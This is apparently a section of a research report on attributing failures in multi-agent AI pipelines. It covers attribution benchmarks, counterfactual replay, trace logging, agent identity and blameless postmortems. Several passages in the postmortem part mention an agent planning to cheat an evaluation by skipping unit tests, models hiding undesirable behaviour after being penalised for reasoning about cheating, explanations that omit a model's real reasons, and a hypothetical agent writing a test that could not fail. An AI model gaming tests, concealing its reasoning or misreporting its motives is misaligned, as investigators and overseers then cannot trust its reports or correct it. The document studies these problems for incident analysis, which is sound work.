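A Who&When log records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues, who built the TraceElephant benchmark, concluded that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. For example, if an agent searches for the wrong year, its output doesn't show whether it misread its instructions or followed them exactly.

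TraceElephant's 220 failures come with full traces, including inputs, tool records and a description of each agent's role. Chen and colleagues gave them to an AI agent that could navigate the trace and look things up. It named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When they removed the inputs and role descriptions, leaving roughly what Who&When provides, accuracy fell to about 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Most of the loss in step accuracy came from removing the inputs. A company that logs only its agents' outputs therefore loses much of the benefit of an AI investigator.

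The full traces also change which procedure works best. On TraceElephant, reading everything at once found the responsible step in 28.1% of runs, while reading step by step found it in 16.7%. On Who&When's short logs, reading step by step did better. For the 44 failures of a coding agent, the rates were 29.6% for reading everything at once and 6.8% for reading step by step. These results also depend on the model, so they don't justify recommending one procedure for all chains.

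### Planted errors and easy guesses

Expert labelling is slow and uncertain, so researchers increasingly plant the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) describes 12,326 failed runs made this way. The software replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then injects a mistake, so it is known where the failure began. The method also produces enough examples to train small specialised models to spot faulty steps.

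Those models score very well on the kind of data they were trained on. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained one that represents each step together with the steps before and after it and the record of the agent that took it. They used the TracerTraj collection, introduced in *AgenTracer* (2026). Its labels come partly from planted faults and partly from replaying failed runs with corrections. ASCon found the right agent in 81.0% of TracerTraj's test runs and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, it found the right agent in 45.7% of runs and the right step in 20.1%.

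ASCon was still useful on the Who&When logs as an aid to a larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 22.3% of the logs by itself and in 43.5% when it also saw ASCon's estimates. That is slightly more than the two separate scores added together, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro must sometimes have found the right step when neither model had ranked it first by itself. ASCon gives a probability for every step, which provides the larger model with more information than a single name would.

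*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap. Its trained detector found 91.4% of the planted errors in a test portion of Who&When Pro, but only 45.4% of the errors in Who&When's short logs and 33.3% in its long ones. Part of the difference arises because the detector had trained on other examples from Who&When Pro. But GPT-5.6 Luna had no such training and, reading step by step, still found 63.6% of the planted errors, compared with 32.0% and 19.0% of the errors in Who&When's short and long logs. A random guess is also more likely to be right on Who&When Pro, at 25.7%, but that is not enough to explain a score twice as high. Planted mistakes are probably easier to recognise than mistakes agents make unprompted.

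*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Reading step by step, two of its three judge models found roughly two to three times as many of the errors in a large synthetic collection as in Who&When, but the third found fewer.

Planting an error in a log sometimes leaves clues to its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines a benchmark called ALFAgent, in which the agents' written reasoning stops after the injected error. Choosing the last step that contains any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. On every benchmark in the audit, at least one predictor matches or beats GPT-4.1 while using little more than a step's position or text and never comparing steps.

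The simplest such rule is to blame the last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests it on τ-bench, where agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. The rule is right for 88% of the failures in one set of airline runs and 96% in one set of retail runs. The labelled error in these sets is nearly always at or next to the end, so a model could score over 90% on the retail runs without using the content of the logs. On other benchmarks, the equivalent rule is to name the first step. A model's score is informative only when compared with the score of the best rule of this kind. At the shop, the last-step rule would attribute every escape to the deployment stage.

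The same suspicion applies to a more surprising finding by Zheng and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models as they read the logs. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier picked the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three methods of prompting the model itself. They conclude that the models hold information about the error that doesn't reach their answers. They may be right, and they also improved the models' answers by strengthening the links between the parts that seem to locate the error and the parts that produce the answer. But the classifiers learned from labelled Who&When logs, and a model's internal activity also reflects a step's position in the log, so some of the gain could come from learning where annotators tend to place the blame.

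### Several defensible answers

Shortcuts make models look better than they are. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests also make models look worse, because they accept only one answer. Suppose an agent searches the web for a figure it could have calculated, and a second agent misreads the result. An analyst who would have calculated the figure blames the search, and one who thinks the search was reasonable blames the misreading. If the answer key lists only the misreading, a model that picks the search gets no credit.

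Three experts, whose experience ranged from 5 to more than 10 years, read the same 289 failed runs. Each expert worked alone and could flag any number of steps. Of the steps that anyone flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8% and only one flagged 56.1%. The work took 346 hours, and a long log took each expert about half an hour.

MP-Bench tests how well a model ranks the steps in a log, with the steps that most experts flagged expected to come first. A perfect ranking scores 1. Each model read every log three times, and the steps were ranked by how often it flagged them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs, compared with 0.31 for random ranking, and 0.44 on long logs, compared with 0.13. In and colleagues, who built the benchmark, conclude that earlier reports of near-random performance came from the design of the tests, not from any weakness in the models.

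This conclusion goes too far, although they are right that a single label can be unfair. Their experts marked every step they thought had contributed, while Who&When labels the earliest error whose correction would have rescued the run. People can agree on that error and still differ widely on which steps contributed. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had to name one agent and one step under a written definition, agreed fairly well even before they discussed the cases, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A score of 0.44 on long logs could also reflect many real mistakes. The main results compare the models with random ranking but not with a single expert, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall a competent person would share.

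The two criticisms are compatible, since a test can count a simple rule's answer as correct on some runs and a sensible answer as wrong on others. Both are reasons not to treat a published accuracy as the chance that an AI investigator will be right about a real incident. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts failures into those with a single faulty point, those in which an error spreads through a chain, and those with several causes. A single label suits the first kind best, but a failure that gets past several reviewers usually has several causes.

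### When an AI writes the root cause analysis

The best result on Who&When is 82% accuracy at identifying the responsible agent in long logs, so about one analysis in five would still blame the wrong agent. That is good enough for a first draft but not for an automatic penalty, such as the one Meta applies to a coding agent's instructions after an incident. A person should check the named step before anyone acts on it.

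A shortlist of steps is safer than a single answer, but less useful than it sounds. On one part of TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' detector ranked the right step first in 35.7% of runs and among its top five in 78.0%. But these logs are so short that a single random guess was right about 12.6% of the time, so five different random guesses would include the right step in roughly 60% of runs.

A more serious problem is that the right answer may not be among the options. Jin and colleagues consider only a model's actions as possible causes, and the other methods also choose among the recorded steps and agents. At the shop, an investigator built this way could name the coding agent or a reviewer. It could not name the conditions the shop most needs to know about, which are the rule that let small changes skip human review and the simulated payment company that made the test useless. An organisation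 can reduce the problem by giving the model the gate's rule, the tests and the reviewers' instructions as well as the trace, and by asking for contributing factors instead of a culprit. The benchmarks do not measure how well models answer that broader question.

The investigating model may also miss what the reviewers missed. If it reads only the trace of the shop's run, it sees the same twelve lines they saw, because nobody opened the checkout code. If it is the same model as a reviewer, it may lack the same knowledge. Opus 4.6, which missed Anthropic's caching bug as a reviewer, might well have cleared the faulty change as an investigator and looked elsewhere for the cause.

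An investigator has an advantage over a reviewer because it knows something went wrong. The shop could tell it that customers paid twice, which should direct it to the retry. The benchmarks suggest that this kind of hindsight helps only modestly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, knowing the correct answer to the task raised step accuracy from 26.1% to 30.3%. For CHIEF, it added about six points on short logs and nothing on long ones. A description of the harm might help more than the answer to a research question, but a company should not assume so.

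Using a model from another developer to investigate is an easy precaution, and results from MP-Bench support it. Repeated runs of GPT-5.1 disagreed with each other much less than different models did, so three matching answers from one model are weak confirmation. With the same number of runs, a mixture of three models scored 0.50 on long logs, compared with 0.44 for the best single model. These tests measured agreement with experts, not whether an investigator is more lenient toward reviewers from its own model family. That risk is inferred from evidence that related models make the same mistakes. Withholding the reviewers' verdicts until the investigator has formed its own view of the code would also be sensible, since models can accept a false claim far more readily when instructed to trust it.

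A manager who reads an AI model's well-argued account of why the second reviewer failed still has little evidence that the second reviewer was responsible. In the MP-Bench tests, an AI judge gave GPT-5.1's reasons for its attributions on long logs an average of 7.6 out of 10 for agreement with the experts' reasons and general quality, but GPT-5.1's ranking of the steps in those logs scored only 0.37.

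The most informative way for a company to test the model is on its own past incidents that people have already investigated thoroughly. It can give the model the traces without the investigators' conclusions and count how often the model identifies the same contributing factors. It should also score a few crude rules on the same incidents, such as always blaming the generator or always blaming the last stage. If the model can't beat these rules, its analyses don't improve the attribution. Planting errors in sound runs would produce more test cases, but the results from Who&When Pro suggest that it would also overstate the model's accuracy.

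## Can investigators rerun the chain to test a suspected cause?

Investigators can often rerun part of a chain to test a suspected cause, which they can't do by reading the log alone. In counterfactual replay, they restore a run to an earlier point, change one thing and let the run continue. Replay is easiest for stages that only read and judge, such as AI reviewers, and hardest once the chain has acted on the outside world. It also depends heavily on what the company was recording before the failure.

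### Restore, change, continue, compare

An investigator might suspect that the shop's reviewers missed the double charge because they were given only the twelve changed lines. To test this, the investigator restores the bug reviewer to the moment before its verdict, with the same model, instructions and messages, and adds only the checkout code to its input. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so the investigator runs the review ten times with the checkout code and then, as a control, ten times from the same point without it.

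Suppose the reviewer objects in nine of the ten reviews with the extra code. If it objects in only one of the control reviews, the missing code explains most of the failure. If it objects in nine of those too, the original approval was bad luck and more context would not help. Without the control, the investigator could not distinguish between these two explanations. Anthropic's back-test of its AI reviewer on the caching bug was a simple replay, but Anthropic reported no control for the extra context.

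*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a similar test that keeps the earlier steps fixed and edits only the context given to a model at one decision. Rerunning the whole task takes more compute, and the results are harder to interpret because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Sometimes, though, the investigator wants to know whether a different action would have saved the whole run, and then the later steps have to continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned this into a score for proposed repairs:

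causal repair = success rate after the changed action − success rate after the original action

Both rates come from the same restored point, with five continuations each. In one of their runs, an agent refunded a customer for late deliveries and then sent an email that failed the final check. One AI model proposed a replacement email. The agent completed the task in 4 of 5 continuations with the new email, and in 1 of 5 when the software repeated the original one:

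4/5 − 1/5 = 80% − 20% = +60 points

Another model proposed increasing a refund one step earlier. All five continuations with the larger refund failed, while three of the five with the original refund succeeded, so that repair scored −60.

Five continuations on each side are too few to settle a single case. If the new email made no difference and five of the ten continuations were going to succeed anyway, at least four of those five would be on the side with the new email about one time in ten. With 20 continuations on each side, a split of 16 to 4 would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 times. Canale and Soulis average over many failures, so the small samples affect their overall scores less than they would affect a company's investigation of one incident.

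### How well AI models choose a repair

ReplayRCA uses a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, apply product recalls and correct stock records. A program checks the final records exactly. The test has 62 systematic failures, meaning the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and rarely recovered when the run restarted from an early point. Thirteen AI models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. They knew that the runs had failed but not why.

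Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at +51.3 points, and the lowest model average was +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results do not reliably rank the models. Five failures remained unrepaired in every continuation from every model. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action cannot correct.

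The control made a large difference to these scores. When the software picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, the agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. An investigator who measured only success after a rerun would have credited those recoveries to a useless diagnosis. Random choice scored −0.6 points when measured against the control.

Replay also reveals the weakness of blaming the last step, a shortcut that scores very well on some tests with labelled answers. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the final step of every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

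These results apply to failures that recur. Half of the agents' 124 failures that ended cleanly were discarded because the agent often succeeded on another attempt or after a restart. When a reviewer misses an error of a kind it usually catches, that failure may be more like the discarded cases. Rerunning the reviewer would mostly show that it normally works, which is useful to know but does not explain why it missed this error.

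A single diagnosis is also less reliable than the averages suggest. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them, and its score on each failure changed by 21 points on average. A company should therefore collect several diagnoses and test each one with a replay.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures as they happened. Five models supervised 87 recorded runs, 25 of which would have succeeded without intervention. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosing failures afterward but was the weakest live supervisor. On the 62 failing runs, its score fell from +45.2 to +30.6. It often used its one intervention early to make the agent read a document or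 an order, and the agent could still make its original mistake afterward.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download and run, tied for first among the supervisors. Only four models took both tests, and only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a statistically significant gap, so GPT-6.1 Sol may be an exception. Still, a company choosing a reviewer should test it on live decisions, including sound ones, rather than rely on how well it explains past failures.

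### Changing more than one action

Shah's Causal Agent Replay offers five interventions, each suited to a different suspected cause. The investigator can have the agent make a decision again, force it to take a particular action, replace the result that a tool returned, edit the conversation so far, or switch to another model from that step onwards. At the shop, forcing the coding agent to include a payment identifier would test whether the twelve lines were the only defect. Changing the result of its payment test to a failure would check whether the agent could have fixed the code if it had received an accurate warning.

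*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to teams in which one agent plans the work and instructs the others. The software divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task and has a model suggest what went wrong in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction, restores the run to just before that point and continues it three times. If at least two continuations succeed, the suggestion counts as validated. If the agents follow the edit in at least two but make little or no progress, the suggestion counts as refuted.

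In one case, the model attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a data file. In the rerun, an edited instruction told the agent to open that file. The agent opened it, but the run still failed. The diagnosis was wrong because the agent had already opened the file in the original run.

In 171 replayed attempts at tasks from the Who&When benchmark, Ma and colleagues validated 27 suggestions, partly validated 8 and refuted 31. The other 105 were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the edit. In one case, the browsing agent was instructed to jump to the end of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved how the agent read PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three of the previously inconclusive cases, so it would have been a mistake to count the earlier failed replays of those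 cases as evidence against the diagnoses.

DoVer's successes are harder to interpret because it has no control that continues the run without an edit. About 18% of the attempts on those tasks succeeded after an edit, and some might have succeeded without one. Luan and colleagues, whom Canale and Soulis cite, found that unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of the failures in their own collection. Ma and colleagues asked the system to reconsider its final answer, which rescued none of 26 failed tasks, but this does not show whether rerunning from the middle without an edit would have rescued any.

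An investigator who edits the conversation also has to decide whether to repair the agent's environment. Suppose an agent deleted a file by mistake. Removing the deletion from the conversation tests how the agent behaves when it doesn't know about its error, but the file is still missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this combination could never have occurred in a real run. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to restore the run to a point before the deletion, or repair both the conversation and the file.

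### A repair that works may not be the original cause

Canale and Soulis distinguish an effective repair from a root cause. They imagine an agent that skips a company policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the refund would rescue the run, and either repair would count under their score. In the run with the faulty email, two models had the agent look up another order nine steps before the email, and this also scored +60.

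At the shop, investigators could use successful replays to establish that adding the identifier, showing the reviewers the checkout code and sending the change to a person would each have prevented the double charges. They could not use the replays to determine which omission was somebody's fault.

Replaying the chain is in effect an experimental version of the but-for test, so it fails in the same cases. If three reviewers approved a faulty change that needed only two approvals, reversing any one approval would still let the change through, so causal repair is zero for each reviewer. The investigator has to reverse two approvals together to see that the reviewers mattered.

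When a failure requires two mistakes, changing one step at a time can overstate the effect of each mistake. Suppose a run fails only if two successive steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it. Redoing only the second step cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 percentage points. Redoing the first step means redoing the second as well, so the rate falls to 9%, a drop of 91 points. The two effects add up to 161 points, although redoing both steps lowers the rate by only 91.

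Shah therefore also calculates Shapley shares, which would give each step 45.5 points in this example. In a synthetic test with a true total of 91, the program assigned 44 and 45 points to the two steps and almost nothing to an irrelevant third. But Shah validated the method only on synthetic systems with known answers, so it is unknown how accurately it divides responsibility for a real agent's failure.

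### When the restored run differs from the original

A restored run can differ from the original even when the saved state appears to have been restored exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from simulated tasks in which tools fail at random, and continued each with a fixed script instead of an AI model. Every restored snapshot was identical to the saved one, but the restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

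The software uses a stream of random numbers to determine which tool calls fail, and the snapshots had not recorded the run's position in that stream. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched the live run.

The usual check, comparing restored copies with one another, would have missed the fault. The five copies of each state always agreed because they all started from the same wrong position. An investigator has to compare a restored copy with the original run, or with a separate run rebuilt from the beginning. Comparing final results would also have missed the fault, because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so the outcome never changed. A model might have switched to another approach after the extra failures, but the experiment did not test this.

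Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone making a claim based on replay should publish a replay certificate, which measures how closely restored runs match the original. They found no such measurement in the earlier methods they compared, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay. ReplayRCA comes closer, because its software re-executes every earlier action and checks that each result is identical before changing anything. This check is practical in a simulated office whose entire state fits in one data structure, but much harder in a company's live systems.

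It is difficult to decide how closely a rerun must match the original. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. When they restored the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the 26 additional runs had failed to match before because of text about when login tokens expired. Comparing only the databases and test results reduced the gap between the two setups from 26 runs to 4.

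A looser comparison can miss important differences, however. In one case, two reconstructions passed all of the checks, but one had used a single login token throughout and the other had used 20. Liu and Lu then had both reconstructions log out and try to change a playlist with the first token. The change succeeded in the reconstruction with 20 tokens but failed in the one with a single token, because logging out had cancelled that token. Counterfactual replay deliberately departs from the recorded run, so differences that had no effect on the original run can start to matter.

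Commercial AI models add variation that investigators cannot remove. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent requests to a model on another company's servers with the same settings and random seed. None of the four comparable answers matched the original, while all 34 matched on a server they controlled. Shah attributes such variation partly to rounding differences that depend on how a provider groups requests. Investigators who use hosted models therefore cannot expect exact repetition and have to compare success rates over many runs.

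The provider may also have changed or retired the model. Canale and Soulis note that a company can keep a fixed version of a model it downloads, but not of one it accesses through a provider. Replaying the shop's failure with a newer reviewer would show whether the current chain would catch the error, which is useful for prevention, but it would be weak evidence about why the old reviewer missed it.

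The outside information that a tool reads also changes over time. Amazon updated its internal guidance after an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki, so the same tool might give sound advice if asked the same question today. To replay the incident, investigators need the wiki page as it was when the tool read it.

Reruns are most limited when the chain has already had real-world effects. Shah uses simulated tools and excludes real ones with lasting effects. The shop cannot charge 340 customers again to test an explanation, so it needs a stand-in for the payment company. The faulty code would pass again if the shop used the stand-in from the coding agent's own test. A better stand-in would reproduce the real company's recorded replies, including late confirmations of payments that had already gone through.

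### What a company needs to record

A record of what each agent wrote is not enough. Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When logs because they contained only messages, so they ran the tasks again and saved a checkpoint at each step. A company investigating a real incident may have no second chance to do this. These are the main records, with cases from earlier in the report where they would matter:

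| Record | Suspicion an investigator could test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Another version would have acted differently | Opus 4.7 found Anthropic's caching bug and Opus 4.6 did not |
| Request and standing instructions | The wording led to the error | Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude's answers |
| Context supplied, including files and retrieved pages | A stage lacked information or relied on something outdated | Amazon's old wiki page |
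| Tool calls and results, with their times | A wrong or late reply misled the agent | The shop's test with a simulated payment company |
| Permissions in force | Narrower access would have prevented the action | The broad role behind the deletion at Amazon |
| Approvals, with what the approver saw and the rule applied | The approver received a poor description, or the rule skipped a necessary check | Kiro's request for authorisation, if it made one |
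| Identity of the agent and of the person it acted for | Someone else took the action | The login shared by the shop's agent and engineer |

Exact replay also requires the state of the software itself, including any stream of random numbers.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is developing a common format for much of this. The format records each operation, such as a model call, as a "span" with a start, an end and named details. A trace links the spans. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of these details so an investigator can follow a chain through software from several companies. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that versions from the past year or so added details of tool calls, document retrieval, evaluation results and workflows.

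The format is not yet stable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development". Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository in June and had published no official release from it by 21 August. Names have already changed between versions, so a company that adopts the conventions should record which version each stage uses.

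A company can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI and still be unable to rerun a chain. According to a tutorial, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, recording the content of prompts and answers is optional, and the project recommends storing it separately. Without that content, a trace could show that a reviewer ran for 40 seconds and used 6,000 tokens, but not which code it read.

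Recording content calls for caution because a trace may contain customers' names, orders and complaints, and an agent with broad access can copy in far more personal data than its task required. Deleting those details protects customers but changes the model's input in a replay. Access tokens are especially dangerous to record because anyone who finds one may be able to use it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that companies often leave tokens unprotected in logs. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting them the following month.

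Storage is usually a smaller problem for text. The failed runs in ReplayRCA averaged about 14,300 tokens, or roughly 60 kilobytes. RADAR reviewed 25,000 changes a day at its busiest, and that many runs of this size would take up about 1.4 gigabytes. But an agent typically resends the earlier conversation with every request, so saving each request in full would multiply the total by more than 30 for a run of 66 steps. It is better to store each message once and refer back to it. Coding agents' runs can be much longer, and copies of databases or whole working environments take far more space.

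A company can limit both problems by deleting routine traces after a fixed period, subject to any legal duty to keep them. The period is hard to choose because a fault can go unnoticed for months. Microsoft's outage in November came from an update released in July, so a company that kept traces for 30 days would have lost the relevant ones before anyone knew about the fault. A reasonable compromise is to keep full content in restricted storage for a few months, and to keep versions, verdicts and approvals, which take little space, for much longer.

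### Recording who acted

If an agent works under a person's account, even a complete set of messages leaves it unclear which of them acted. NIST's August post says that sharing credentials like this undermines accountability, and that each agent should have its own identifier and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. With such an identifier, the shop's log would show that the coding agent edited the file on behalf of a named engineer.

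NIST has not yet finished a standard or practice guide for this. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how agents could log their actions and intentions in a form nobody can secretly alter, and how to link each action to the person who authorised it. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments but is still collecting more before it drafts a project description, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI".) On 27 October, NIST published a second post in its series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management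 Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Guidance on keeping evidence is also voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, includes collecting, retaining and analysing evidence among its ten practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

Companies can already separate agents from people using existing methods cited in NIST's post, including OAuth 2.0, which lets a person grant software limited access without sharing a password. Linking actions to approvals is harder because, as the post warns, people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. A log can then prove that an engineer approved a deletion while wrongly suggesting that they considered it. Recording the description the engineer saw, and how long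 it was open before they clicked, would help an investigator judge whether the approval was a real check.

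## How does a blameless postmortem work when some participants are AI systems?

A blameless postmortem asks why people's actions made sense to them at the time and punishes nobody for an honest mistake, so that they feel safe answering honestly. A good record can show that an engineer approved a change after four seconds, but not why four seconds seemed enough, so someone has to ask the engineer. Promising not to punish people still matters when AI systems wrote and reviewed the change, because people chose those systems, wrote their instructions and set the rules for release. The AI systems need different treatment because promising not to punish a model achieves nothing, and a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

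### Why investigators promise not to punish

Aviation adopted the idea decades before software companies did. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of the regulator. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension, and the industry learns about hazards that have not yet caused a crash.

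The best-known account in software is Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, first published in 2012 by John Allspaw, who later became technology chief of the online marketplace Etsy. Engineers who contributed to an outage describe what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed. Allspaw argues against punishing them because, after a punishment, engineers leave out details, managers learn less about how the work really gets done, and the weakness behind the failure stays in place for someone else to run into.

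Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's book on site reliability engineering, makes this routine. Any data loss, outage above a set size, or fault that monitoring missed calls for a postmortem. The postmortem's writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. The chapter describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service, and who received two bonuses from colleagues because he reversed it within four minutes. Google credits the practice with fewer outages but gives no figures.

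Allspaw drew on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who criticises the "bad apple" theory that an organisation becomes safe by removing unreliable people. Dekker instead proposes a just culture, in which an organisation tries to learn from mistakes while still holding people accountable. *How Complex Systems Fail*, a 1998 essay by the physician Richard Cook, makes an argument close to Reason's Swiss cheese model. It says that a serious accident needs several faults to combine, so naming one as the root cause misdescribes what happened.

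### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, once people know what happened. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives an example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). A chemical tank overflowed and injured several workers, and the official report concluded that the control room operator had enough evidence to know the tank was filling.

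Leveson checked what the operator could see at each moment. The panel showed the valve as closed because it displayed the command he had sent, not the valve's actual position. The flow meter showed no flow, and a colleague at the tank saw none either. The operator didn't know that an alarm that should have sounded at 7.5 feet was broken. An alarm set at a higher level did sound, but it gave a false warning about once a month, and he had a more important alarm to deal with elsewhere in the plant.

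The investigators noted that the operator could have called up a graph showing the flow. Leveson responds by citing Dekker's distinction between data that were available somewhere and data that a busy person could observe in practice. The operator had no reason to open the graph.

Readers can easily make the investigators' mistake with the shop's twelve lines. Anyone who knows that 340 customers paid twice will notice the missing payment identifier immediately. The reviewers could have read the checkout code, but they had no reason to from a routine change with a passing test.

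### Asking the same questions of every controller

Leveson's method for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), treats an accident as a failure of control. Every person, organisation or machine that directs part of the work counts as a controller. For each one, the investigator asks what it was required to do, what it did, what it assumed, and which circumstances made its action seem right. The investigator starts with the physical events and works upwards, adding any controller whose decision helps explain another's action.

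MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies these questions to Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and crashed because the runway was too short. Someone looking for one root cause could stop at the pilots, who had talked about other things for 40 seconds when the rules required silence and hadn't confirmed that their compass matched the runway.

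The CAST analysis, by a Comair pilot, also examines why the pilots thought they were in the right place. Their chart did not show how construction had changed the taxi route. The airport had faxed Comair a notice about the changes, but the airline's process did not pass it on. Comair also had no procedure for checking the compass against the runway. One tired air traffic controller was doing two jobs, although verbal guidance called for two people. Blaming the pilots would have left all these conditions in place for the next crew.

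In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that such systemic factors recur across many accidents, so correcting them prevents more losses than correcting the immediate error. That is plausible, but there is little evidence for CAST itself. The most careful comparison she reports, at a fertiliser plant, tested a related method for predicting hazards before an accident. CAST also takes time, and the investigator still has to decide how far up the organisation to look for causes.

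An AI model can be one of the controllers. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) analyses a model that scored hospital patients for a programme of extra care. Patients above the 97th percentile joined automatically, and doctors assessed those above the 55th. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. The model was meant to find patients with complex needs, but its engineers had trained it to predict future insurance claims, and some groups claim less than their health would suggest.

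For the model, asking why the action seemed right therefore leads directly to a choice people made. The engineers had no better measure of need and had limited awareness of the medical and social context. The administrators approved a model whose workings they could not see, and neither group received feedback about its results. Walsh and Schulker add that the doctors trusted the model and had similar biases, so their assessments were a weak safeguard.

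### What changes when a participant is a model

Allspaw's argument for withholding punishment hardly applies to a model, which does not leave details out of a log to protect its job. An investigator can write that the bug reviewer missed the defect without making the next investigation harder. But penalising a model during training can deprive investigators of evidence, much as punishing people can. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide undesirable behaviour. A developer who wants a model's written reasoning to help investigators has to be careful about training on it.

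Investigators should also ask whether an AI system had good intentions instead of assuming that it did. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests. The shop's coding agent wrote a test that could not reveal a double charge. This may have been an innocent simplification, or the agent's training may have favoured passing tests by any available means. An investigator should look for evidence of either explanation before choosing a remedy.

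People in a postmortem explain why they acted, and a model will do the same if asked. But a model asked in a fresh session has no memory of the run, so it can only read the log and produce a plausible explanation, as any other model could. Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models became more likely to answer A on new questions, yet their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, so the study shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is today.

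Investigators should therefore test the reasons an agent gives. Suppose the coding agent had written that a retry was safe because the shared file handled only harmless requests, such as those for delivery prices. The shop can replay the run several times with and without a note that the checkout also uses the file. If the agent includes an identifier far more often with the note, its stated reason fits its behaviour.

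Repeated runs also help check for hindsight bias, which is much harder to do with people. The shop can mix the twelve lines with 50 ordinary changes and give them to fresh sessions of the bug reviewer, without mentioning payments. If only 2 sessions in 20 object to the retry, it was unrealistic to expect this reviewer to catch it with the information it had. Engineers who haven't heard about the incident can take the same test, but only once each.

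### Evidence that the vendor holds

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failure into system factors (such as training and standing instructions), contextual factors (such as the task and the tools), and cognitive errors. They use "cognitive errors" to mean observable faults in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses and acts, and they stress that the term does not imply a human-like mind. The distinction helps in choosing a fix. More context may help if the shop's bug reviewer never received the checkout code, but it will not help if the reviewer read that code and still didn't connect it with payments.

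The shop can examine most contextual factors itself, but its vendor holds much of the evidence about the system. The vendor may be the only one who knows whether it changed the model, its hidden instructions or the surrounding software that week. The evidence can also disappear quickly. Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default when Ezell and colleagues wrote, and it had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing.

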